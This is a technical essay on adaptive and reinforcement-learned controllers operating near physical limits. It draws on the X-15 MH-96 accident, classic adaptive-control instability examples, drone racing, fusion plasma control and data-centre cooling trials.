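Adaptive controllers can adjust to changes in the plant without engineers having to run new tests. The US Air Force began work on such controllers in 1956. Its newest aircraft flew through such a wide range of speeds and altitudes that the same movement of a control surface could have a large effect at one moment and almost none a few minutes later. Engineers usually dealt with this by changing the controller's gain according to measurements of the surrounding air. Gregory explains in *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar* that this method required accurate aerodynamic data for every flight condition, and air measurements that were unavailable at high altitudes.

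The Air Force chose the X-15, a rocket aircraft dropped from a B-52 bomber at about 45,000 feet, as the hardest available test of adaptive control. From December 1961, the third of the three X-15s carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Minneapolis-Honeywell.

### Finding the limit by reaching it

The MH-96 converted the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of rotation. It multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates by a gain $K$ and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. The aircraft follows the desired rate closely, whatever its aerodynamic properties, if $K$ is high enough, but the actuator loop oscillates if $K$ is too high.

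The controller therefore raised its gain until a small oscillation began, and held it there. In simplified form,

$$\frac{dK}{dt}=c\,(A_0-A),$$

where $A$ is the size of the actuator's motion in the band of frequencies where instability first appears, $A_0$ is a preset threshold and $c$ sets the speed of adjustment. The gain rises while $A$ is below the threshold and falls while it is above. Gregory states that this design doesn't need the usual gain margin. In trials on an F-101 fighter, the oscillation ran at four cycles per second and was too small for the pilots to notice.

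A controller at this setting has no gain margin, so its safety depends on how quickly it can lower the gain and on whether $A$ indicates how close the loop is to instability. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes two situations in which $A$ did not.

Lost motion (slack in the mechanical linkage) caused the first problem. In the thin air at high altitude, the tail surfaces had almost no effect, so the gain rose to its maximum. As the aircraft descended, the surfaces became effective again and the gain should have dropped. But the slack absorbed small movements, so no oscillation developed until a disturbance was large enough to exceed the slack. Until then, the gain could stay well above the stability limit.

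Large commands caused the other problem. The electronics could carry signals only up to a certain size, and a large, slow command filled that range and masked the small, fast oscillation. The measured $A$ then fell while the loop was oscillating, so the controller raised the gain further. On two flights, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. On one of them, the pilot had commanded only modest pitch together with some roll. The actuators reached their maximum speed, which added lag. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, the pitch commands left nothing for roll.

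The controller lowered the gain in response to pilot activity, turbulence and electrical noise, because it treated them as oscillation. NASA found that the MH-96's gain was above or below the critical value most of the time.

### Benefits over 65 flights

The MH-96 flew 65 times and reached an altitude of 108 kilometres. During those flights, the pressure of the oncoming air varied from almost zero to about 90 kilopascals, yet the aircraft's response stayed nearly constant. Engineers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data to design the controller, and it still worked when they changed the aircraft. They once coated one side of the horizontal tail with about half an inch of experimental heat-resistant material, with no effect on handling.

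In ordinary flight, pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain controllers of the other two X-15s. The damping of those aircraft varied, but it stayed high enough that pilots couldn't feel the difference. The MH-96 was better outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, where its higher gain removed oscillations before the aerodynamic forces built up. One pilot said the aircraft left him time to check his instruments and even to sightsee.

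Adaptation also compensated for broken parts. Each axis had two electronic channels, and if one failed, the controller raised the gain of the other. Only two lasting faults affected performance in the 65 flights, and the pilot noticed one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight more failures that had made no difference in flight. Compensating for failures made the aircraft more reliable, but a pilot could lose a channel without knowing it.

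### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the last of the 65 flights. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct it to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | The motor of an experiment begins arcing and disturbs the electrical system for 2 minutes 46 seconds |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and instruments |
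| 1:33 | He rocks the wings for an experiment, exceeds the planned angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:21 | He reports losing the pitch and roll dampers |
| 2:44 | The aircraft is near its peak of about 261,000 feet |
| 2:58 | He begins firing the control rockets by hand |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 begins a violent oscillation |
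| 4:47 | The aircraft starts to break up |

An instrument with two display modes probably made the drift worse. It was in a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and Adams made corrections as if it were in the normal mode. Ground controllers had seen the erratic data and heard his reports of malfunctions, but they told him he was in good shape 36 seconds before he reported the spin.

After the spin, the tail surfaces swung back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second. The procedure required Adams to switch off the MH-96 when he took over the control rockets, but he had not done so. Barshi and colleagues think switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

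### Two accounts of the accident

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, simulated the flight with a detailed model of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, 80 seconds into the simulation. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15 degrees, left its planned path near the peak and entered a spinning dive, while the adaptive gains oscillated. They conclude that the fault changed the plant more than the controller's adjustable gain could compensate for.

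They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, and the aircraft completed the flight despite the same fault. The new controller combines fixed gains for ten flight conditions with an adaptive part whose stability they can prove. When a surface reaches its limit of travel, the controller calculates how much of the tracking error this limit causes and excludes that part from learning. Otherwise it would keep adjusting its parameters in response to an error that no adjustment could remove. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), a later paper, also describes a controller that accounts for limits on how far the surfaces can move.

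In NASA's analyses, the adaptive system played a later and narrower part in the accident. Barshi and colleagues trace the start of the accident to the arcing motor, the displays and the decision to continue the flight. In their account, the MH-96 destroyed the aircraft after it had come out of the spin. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) also stress in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that electrical and instrument failures affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion.

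The accounts also differ in the kind of saturation they consider. Dydek and colleagues limit how far a surface can move, to 30 degrees on a healthy surface and 6 on the damaged one. NASA's explanations involve limits on how fast the surfaces can move and the electronic saturation that masked the oscillation. A controller that handles limits on travel might still fail at a limit on speed, as the Gripen accidents showed. The successful simulation is therefore weak evidence that the new design would have survived the final dive.

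The simulation's designers had no flight recordings and built the sequence from radio transcripts, so the simulation is not a replay of the flight.

 They could not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

Dydek claims in *Guaranteed margins and performance for an adaptive flight control system* that with a modern design, all of the nearly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely. The simulation doesn't support such a broad claim, because it doesn't include the misread instrument or the noisy electrical supply.

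The accident is also weak evidence of how dangerous adaptive control is in general. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The three X-15s made 199 flights, and an accident equally likely on any flight would have had a 33% chance of happening on the adaptive aircraft.

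### Stable in theory, unstable with a faster actuator

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. In the 1970s, theorists developed adaptive controllers that they could prove stable, assuming the plant had the same form as the designer's model. Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein showed in the early 1980s that the controllers' stability depended heavily on that assumption.

In their example, the designer models the plant as $dy/dt=-y+2u$ and wants its output to follow a reference model, $dy_m/dt=-3y_m+3r$, where $r$ is the command. The controller is $u=k_r r-k_y y$, and the correct gains are $k_r=1.5$ and $k_y=1$. With the error $e=y-y_m$, the controller adjusts its gains by

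$$\frac{dk_r}{dt}=-e\,r,\qquad \frac{dk_y}{dt}=e\,y.$$

For the assumed plant, the quantity $V=e^2+2(k_r-1.5)^2+2(k_y-1)^2$ changes at the rate $-6e^2$. It can never grow, so the error and both gains stay bounded.

The real plant in the example has an additional fast component, $229/(s^2+30s+229)$, whose motion dies out about 15 times faster than the modelled plant's. This component would hardly matter with fixed gains, since $k_y could rise from 1 to 17 before the loop became unstable. But at 16.1 radians per second it adds enough lag to exactly invert the plant's output relative to its input.

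Rohrs and his co-authors applied a command of $0.3+1.85\sin 16.1t$. The adjustment rule raises the gain $k_r$ when the part of the output in phase with the command is too small. Here the output oscillates in the opposite direction to the command, so a higher gain increases the mismatch, which raises the gain again, and the loop became unstable.

A constant command can lead to the same result. With $r=2$, every pair of gains with $k_r=k_y+0.5$ gives the correct steady output, so the error doesn't determine which pair the controller uses. Adding a measurement disturbance of $0.5\sin 16.1t$ makes $k_y$ drift. The disturbance averages zero, but $dk_y/dt$ contains its square, whose average is positive. Averaging the equations gives an initial drift of about 0.07 per second. $k_y$ reaches 5 after about 44 seconds, 10 after about 69 and the stability limit after about 76. When $k_y$ is 5, the average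 output is still within about 3% of its target.

Critics replied that the example excites the plant at a frequency where the model is badly wrong. That is true, but a designer who is unaware of the fast component can't tell which frequencies to avoid.

### Drift and bursting

Brian Anderson described a related failure, called bursting, in 1985. It begins when a controller works so well that its measurements contain little information about the plant, as in the previous section.

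Suppose a plant follows $x(t+1)=1.2x(t)+bu(t)$ with a true actuator strength of $b=1$. The controller estimates this strength as $\hat b$ and pushes with $u=-0.7x/\hat b$. With a correct estimate, each deviation halves at every step. The cycle then runs as follows:

1. The plant settles, the pushes become tiny, and small sensor errors dominate the data.
2. The estimate $\hat b$ drifts downwards, which makes the controller push harder. Until $\hat b$ reaches 0.58, this makes deviations die out faster, so the loop appears to improve.
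3. Below 0.318, the loop is unstable. At 0.30, each deviation changes sign and grows by 13% per step, so a deviation of 0.01 would reach 1 in 37 steps.
4. The large pushes now reveal the actuator's true strength. The estimator corrects $\hat b$, the oscillation dies out, and the drift begins again.

The long quiet periods between bursts can look like evidence of a good controller. If the plant's actuator is limited, a burst may take the plant outside its recoverable set, and the better estimate then comes too late to bring it back.

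### Repairs and their costs

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small. In the Rohrs example with a constant command, the disturbance initially causes an error of up to 0.53, so a dead zone of 0.6 would prevent the drift. But the controller would also not adapt to a steady error of up to 0.6, which is 30% of the target. The designer also has to know the size of the disturbance, because one large enough to push the error past the dead zone would restart the drift.

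Bounds keep the parameters within a fixed range. Limiting $k_y$ to 8 would leave room for the plant's gain to double. However, the designer needs to know roughly where the stability limit is, and the controller can't adapt to a plant change that requires a gain beyond the bound.

Leakage continually pulls the parameters back towards their starting values. Adding $-0.05(k_y-1)$ to the adjustment of $k_y$, and a matching term to the adjustment of $k_r$, would stop the drift at about 2.8. A leakage rate of 0.01 would only delay the instability. But leakage also erases useful learning. At a rate of 0.05, a controller with nothing new to learn from loses half of its learning in 14 seconds. The modern X-15 controller of Dydek and colleagues avoids much of this loss by applying leakage only after the parameters exceed a stated bound.

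Designers can also require a minimum level of excitation and add a test signal when excitation falls below it. The test signal disturbs the plant, and it must be at frequencies where the model is accurate. In the Rohrs example, a strong signal at 16.1 radians per second caused the instability.

### NASA's controller for launch vehicles

NASA later reused the MH-96's idea of adjusting a single gain, but applied it to a conventional controller with tested margins. In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, Orr and VanZwieten cite a review that found better guidance and control might have mitigated 41% of launch failures between 1990 and 2002. They wanted a controller that would do almost nothing on a normal flight but help when the rocket behaved differently from its model.

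Their algorithm multiplies the conventional controller's output by $k_T=k_0+k_a$, where $k_0$ is a fixed minimum and $k_a$ follows

$$\frac{dk_a}{dt}=\frac{k_{\max}-k_a}{k_{\max}}\,a\,e_r^2-\alpha k_a y_s-\beta(k_T-1).$$

The first term raises the gain when the rocket departs from the desired motion, measured by $e_r$, and shrinks to zero as $k_a$ approaches its maximum. The second lowers the gain when $y_s$, the strength of high-frequency oscillation in the commands, increases. The third, called leakage, returns the multiplier to 1. The constants $a$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each effect.

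For a conventional controller with a gain margin of 6 decibels, Orr and VanZwieten give the example of a minimum gain of 0.5 and a maximum of 2. A gain of 2 is the stability limit of the nominal rocket. They allow a maximum slightly above that limit because a failure might weaken the rocket's response and make a higher gain necessary. The bound alone therefore doesn't guarantee stability, and near the maximum the adaptive controller relies on detecting oscillation, as the MH-96 did. Unlike the MH-96's analogue electronics, its digital filters don't saturate and mask the oscillation.

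NASA tested the algorithm in 2013 on an F/A-18 fighter programmed to respond like a large rocket. It then adopted the algorithm for the Space Launch System, which first flew in November 2022. The algorithm is designed to do almost nothing during a normal launch, so the F/A-18 flights, in which engineers could imitate failures, are a more informative test.

### Policies that update in service

Research from 2025 and 2026 rarely compares learned policies with these cases, so any lessons have to come from comparing the mechanisms. One close parallel is that saturation can interfere with the process that should correct the controller. Saturation in the MH-96 masked the signal that should have lowered the gain, and a saturated output in a neural network slows the learning that should undo a bad update.

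Drift can also occur whenever a policy learns from records of its own quiet operation. Monitoring reward may not reveal it, since the output in the Rohrs example stayed close to its target while the gain rose fivefold. Engineers would have to measure the margin itself after an update.

NASA's bounded design is harder to transfer to a network. Its single multiplier has a known effect on the loop's gain, but limiting the size of a network's parameters doesn't directly limit how strongly the network reacts. A designer could instead let the network change a conventional controller's command by at most 20% in either direction. The effective gain would then stay between 0.8 and 1.2 times the conventional controller's gain, though a correction that changes quickly requires a stricter check than the gain margin. The network also couldn't make the larger changes that some failures require.

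Operators can avoid some of the older problems by updating a policy in batches and freezing it between updates. Dydek notes that conventional margins apply once an adaptive controller's parameters have settled, but not while they are changing. Engineers can at least measure a frozen policy's margins before it goes into service. Small losses of margin can still add up over many updates, so engineers need to test every version against the original requirement, not just against the previous version.

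## What machines run near their limits have shown

Learned controllers have run racing drones, an experimental fusion reactor and the cooling plants of two large buildings close to a limit. Researchers have published both successes and failures for these machines, along with results for conventional controllers.

### Racing drones in an instrumented hall

A racing drone has to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible. Its motors have a maximum thrust and the gates have hard edges, so it operates close to two limits. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two optimal controllers, which compute their actions from a model of the drone. Trajectory tracking calculates the fastest possible flight in advance, then tries to reach each point on it at the planned time. Contouring control follows a path but adjusts its timing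 as it goes. The learned policy had no planned path. It was rewarded for the distance it gained towards the centre of the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating quickly, and it lost 10 points for a collision and gained 10 for finishing.

The designers used the same simple model for all three controllers, then tested each one on that model with some random variation, on a more realistic simulation and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs.

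| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | no finish, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no finish, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust throughout, so a drone that falls behind the plan has none left to catch up. Earlier teams made the two optimal controllers more reliable by slowing them down. One team planned for less thrust than the drone could deliver and completed every flight, but its laps took 6.12 seconds. The other tuned contouring control by hand and accepted laps of 5.8 seconds. The learned policy was faster than both but failed in 15% of its real runs, so an operator who had to avoid crashes might still prefer the 6.12-second controller.

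Song and colleagues also tested whether the learning algorithm or the reward explained the difference. They trained two policies with the same algorithm and no domain randomisation, one to follow the precomputed flight and one to make progress towards the gates. Both worked on the design model, but only the second got through every gate in the realistic simulation, and it passed further from the gate edges. So training for performance doesn't always leave less margin than a conventional design. Here the conventional objective tied the drone to a plan that already used all its thrust, while the gate-progress objective left it free to take another route after a deviation.

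The researchers then built a drone with a maximum thrust of 12 times its own weight and flew it five times for three laps each. It reached full throttle and 108 kilometres per hour, and completed all 15 laps. On one flight an old battery lost so much voltage that the thrust dropped noticeably, but the drone just slowed down and kept flying. Five crash-free flights are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a crash rate of up to 45% per flight.

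In June 2022, the policy recorded faster laps than three champion pilots. It flew a shorter path and passed closer to the gates. Song and colleagues attribute this partly to motion-capture cameras in the hall, which measured its position almost perfectly, so it needed less distance from the gate edges. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) had an average lap 1.27% faster than a champion pilot's in an arena with such instruments, but 3.65% slower than the fastest human without them.

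### Racing without external measurements

Autonomous drones with onboard cameras had also begun to beat champions. In 2022 a system called Swift, with a learned policy and a stereo camera on board, won several races against champion-level pilots. The rules of a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 were stricter, limiting each drone to a single camera and motion sensors and allowing no external tracking at any stage.

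*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology. A small neural network sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, and the drone reached about 100 kilometres per hour. It beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. None of the three has a recorded finishing time against it, and the drone has no recorded time for the final.

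The team trained six policies for the event and named each after its fastest time in seconds. M16 needed 16.56 seconds for two laps, and M23 needed about 40% longer. The designers controlled how cautious each policy was in several ways:

- They made the gates smaller in the simulator. The real openings were 1.5 metres wide, but M23 trained with openings of 0.40 metres and M16 mostly with 0.55. M23 therefore had to pass within 20 centimetres of the centre, which left 55 centimetres to the real edge. Part of that distance was for the drone's own body, because the simulated drone was a single point.
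- They limited the reward for speed. M22 and M23 earned nothing extra for approaching a gate faster than 10 metres per second.
- They chose how much to vary the simulated drone. Most of its parameters varied by up to 50% for M23 and 45% for M16, but a few varied by only 15% or 20% for M16.

The smaller gates alone can't explain the difference in speed, because M16 had only 7.5 centimetres less distance at most gates than M23.

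M23 completed 38 of 43 flights, and the team attributes most of its mishaps to development work or hardware. M17, which won the time trial, completed 5 of 7. Bahnam and colleagues see a clear trade-off between speed and robustness, but if M17 and M23 were equally reliable, a gap this large would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. In simulation, all six policies completed about 90% of their runs. The simulator did not accurately represent the position-estimation errors that caused some of the real crashes.

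Both of M17's crashes began in the accelerometer, which could measure up to 16 g. The motors could produce only about 7 g, but vibration and noise pushed the readings past the sensor's limit. The sensor then gave wildly wrong values, which made the estimate of the drone's position diverge. Distance from the gate edges couldn't protect against this, because the drone was steering by a wrong position. The team added a check that compares the accelerometer's readings with predictions from a model of the drone, and uses the predictions when the two differ by more than 22 metres per second squared. M17 completed all three of its flights with this check, compared with two of four without it. This is encouraging, but three flights are too few to measure a crash rate.

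High thrust also bent the camera cables, which then touched other hardware and picked up interference. The share of corrupted images ranged from 8% to 75% over ten flights. The drone could finish both laps with half of its images corrupted. On the flight with 75% corrupted, it covered more than 25 metres without a valid image, passed one gate and hit the next.

On the fastest lap, the forces on the drone sometimes differed from the model by more than 30%. Bahnam and colleagues take the successful lap as evidence that strong randomisation lets a policy work outside its nominal design range. However, most of M16's parameters had varied by more than 30% in training, so the lap was not necessarily outside its training range. Excessive randomisation can also keep a policy from learning its task well, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) gives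 this as the reason some earlier policies for courses with obstacles had low success rates.

### A fusion plasma with an adjustable threshold

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Higher plasma pressure produces more fusion power, but it can also trigger a tearing instability, in which the magnetic field lines break and reconnect. This can end in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage a large reactor. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller trained to operate the magnetic coils that shape the plasma. *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller trained to raise the pressure without causing a tearing instability, and its test on the DIII-D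 tokamak in San Diego.

They first trained a neural network on past experiments to predict how likely a tearing instability was 25 milliseconds later. Its output $T$, which they call tearability, lies between 0 and 1. The controller then learned by trial and error on this network, adjusting the power of the heating beams and the shape of the plasma. Its reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T<k\\ k-T & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

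where $\beta_N$ is the normalised plasma pressure and $k$ is a threshold that the researchers chose. With $k=0.5$ and a pressure of 2.3, the reward is 2.3 at a tearability of 0.49 but −0.01 at 0.51. A good policy therefore raises the pressure until the tearability is close to the threshold, and a lower threshold makes it more cautious.

The researchers compared three thresholds with a conventional controller that held the pressure constant. Each row describes one discharge, a single run of the plasma.

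| Controller | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Pressure 1.7 | Stable |
| Conventional | Pressure 2.3 | Instability at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Learned | $k=0.2$ | Tearability below 0.2 until 5 s, large instability at 5.5 s |
| Learned | $k=0.5$ | Stable to the planned end, tearability just below 0.5 |
| Learned | $k=0.7$ | Stable to the planned end, tearability around 0.7 from 3.5 s |

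With the threshold set to $k=0.5$, the learned controller achieved a higher total pressure over time than the stable conventional discharge. Of the three thresholds, only the lowest, which was the most cautious, failed. In that case, the prediction network predicted the problem 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller commanded a reduction in beam power. But the power was already at a lower bound that the operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. The researchers had not included this bound in training. A controller with a low threshold often reduces the power, so this one often reached the bound and could not reduce the power any further.

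In this failure, as on the X-59, more margin in one quantity left less in another. That doesn't show that caution is harmful in general, because a policy trained with the bound in place might have learned to keep some beam power in reserve. Seo and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal threshold, but with one discharge at each setting they can't establish where it is, or even that 0.5 is safer than 0.7.

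The threshold is also a less direct margin than a distance or a temperature, because tearability is the output of another network. Seo and colleagues estimate that a 10% error in the measured electron density changes tearability by about 20% on average, so a reading of 0.49 could correspond to a true value of about 0.6. They also report that the controller's actions reduced tearability in 98.6% of 1,000 sampled plasma states above 0.5. But the network used to train the controller also predicted these reductions, so the network's errors wouldn't show up in the result.

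The comparison also does not isolate the effect of learning. The conventional controller held a fixed pressure and had no forecast of instability, so part of the improvement may come from having a forecast. An earlier controller that switched the beam power according to a simpler stability prediction is a closer comparison. The learned controller reached a higher pressure than that one despite less plasma rotation and other conditions that made tearing more likely, but the two did not run side by side.

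### Cooling plants in two buildings

In 2018 Google gave an algorithm direct control of the cooling in several data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that an earlier version, which only made recommendations, had cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%. Public evidence about this system is thin, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning. DeepMind, Google and the building company Trane later published much more detail about trials elsewhere, on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

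*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller that chose, every five minutes, target temperatures, water flows and which equipment to run. It was rewarded for saving energy. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions, which a program could check exactly, and 24 on later measurements such as water temperature, which the controller could only predict.

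Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and each constrained measurement for up to 100,000 possible actions. The controller rejected an action if the average prediction plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions exceeded the limit. For a limit of 45°F (7.2°C), an average prediction of 44.6°F with a standard deviation of 0.3°F would pass, but the same average with a standard deviation of 0.6°F would not. This back-off from the limit grows where the networks disagree, usually because they have little data. It can't protect against an error that all ten networks share. From the remaining actions, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of its decisions, it explored, favoring promising actions whose effects were uncertain.

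Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days, and the researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller cut energy use by 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. It broke the constraints on measurements about as often as the rule-based controller. If it exceeded a limit by more than the tolerated amount, or found no permitted action, the rule-based controller took over.

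The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand. Luo and colleagues suggest that the equipment was then close to its maximum capacity, which left the controller fewer options. Both trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so they provide less evidence about the hottest days, when the plants have the least spare capacity.

The limits also changed during the trials. Building managers had never had to write down all their constraints, and the first list sometimes left the controller with no permitted action. The engineers found that the conventional controller took actions that the list prohibited for the learned one, and they relaxed some constraints. This was reasonable, since the old controller had been running the buildings that way, but it means the violation rate partly depends on how the engineers adjusted the limits.

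The learned controller also removed a margin that nobody had planned. In some situations it aimed for the warmest supply water that the 45°F limit allowed. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor, so a setting of 45°F produced water at 43°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the water exactly to the limit. This saved energy, but if a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2°F above the limit until the controller adapted. Luo and colleagues saw a sudden recalibration like this in their data, and retrained the networks every day partly because the plant kept changing.

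The trials also confirm that a good controller's records can be a poor source of training data. The rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much data as the learned one, but it nearly always responded the same way to a given situation. Networks trained on its records often ignored the actions and predicted energy use from the weather and demand alone. The researchers eventually trained only on the learned controller's data, which included exploratory actions.

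### How the failures compare

The drones and the plasma failed abruptly, and the cooling plants did not.

| Machine | Who set the distance from the limit | What ran out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing drone | The racing team, through gate size, speed reward and randomisation | Accelerometer range or valid images | Crash |
| Plasma at $k=0.2$ | The researchers, through the threshold | Room to reduce beam power | Disruption |
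| Cooling plant | Building managers and engineers, through the constraints | Permitted actions, or accuracy of prediction | Small violation or return to the old controller |

Much of this difference comes from the systems being controlled. Water in a cooling system warms over minutes, and going a degree or two past a limit usually does little damage. The cooling plant also had a conventional controller that could take over safely. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour and a plasma that has begun to tear have no comparable fallback.

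The drones' designers had set a margin on distance to the gates, but the drones failed when a sensor reached the end of its range. The fusion controller had a margin on predicted instability and failed when an actuator reached its lower bound. The Gripen that crashed in Stockholm also reached a limit other than the written one. In each case, the engineers could have found the second limit by recording how much of every sensor's and actuator's range the machine used.

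None of these projects deliberately pushed the real machine progressively further past a specification limit to find where it failed, so the available evidence comes mostly from accidents. In a fourth discharge at DIII-D, the researchers added another source of heating, and then an unrelated fault disrupted control of the plasma current. Tearability rose above the threshold, and the learned controller brought it down again. The plasma was later lost because the current was too low. The controller's response suggests some tolerance for unplanned conditions, but the discharge didn't measure how much.

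The Delft drone also raced against three others, although its policy couldn't detect other drones. It flew more than twice as fast as the slowest competitor, caught up with other drones and collided with one. More margin against errors in thrust or drag would not have helped, because the policy had no measurement of the other drone.

### The missing failures

Teams are more likely to publish a controller that worked than one that crashed, so these cases probably overstate how well learned controllers do near their limits. Two other autonomous teams in Abu Dhabi, KAIST and Fly for Future, have no recorded finishing time in their quarter-finals, and the winner's success rates don't include their crashes. Electronics Cooling (2018) noted that much of Google's data from its data centres remained unpublished.

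Selection can also occur within one project. In the DIII-D session, all but one of the discharges run before the learned controller took over ended in disruption, while only two of those run afterwards did. The researchers ran the two groups one after the other instead of assigning discharges at random, so other changes during the session may have contributed to the difference.

The effect of selection can be large when each team makes few attempts. Suppose 20 teams each have a controller that completes 70% of its flights, and each flies seven times. The chance that at least one team completes all seven is 82%. If only that team publishes, readers will see a perfect record for a controller that crashes on three flights out of ten. Counting every team's attempts would correct this, but outsiders can do that in only a few settings, such as competitions.
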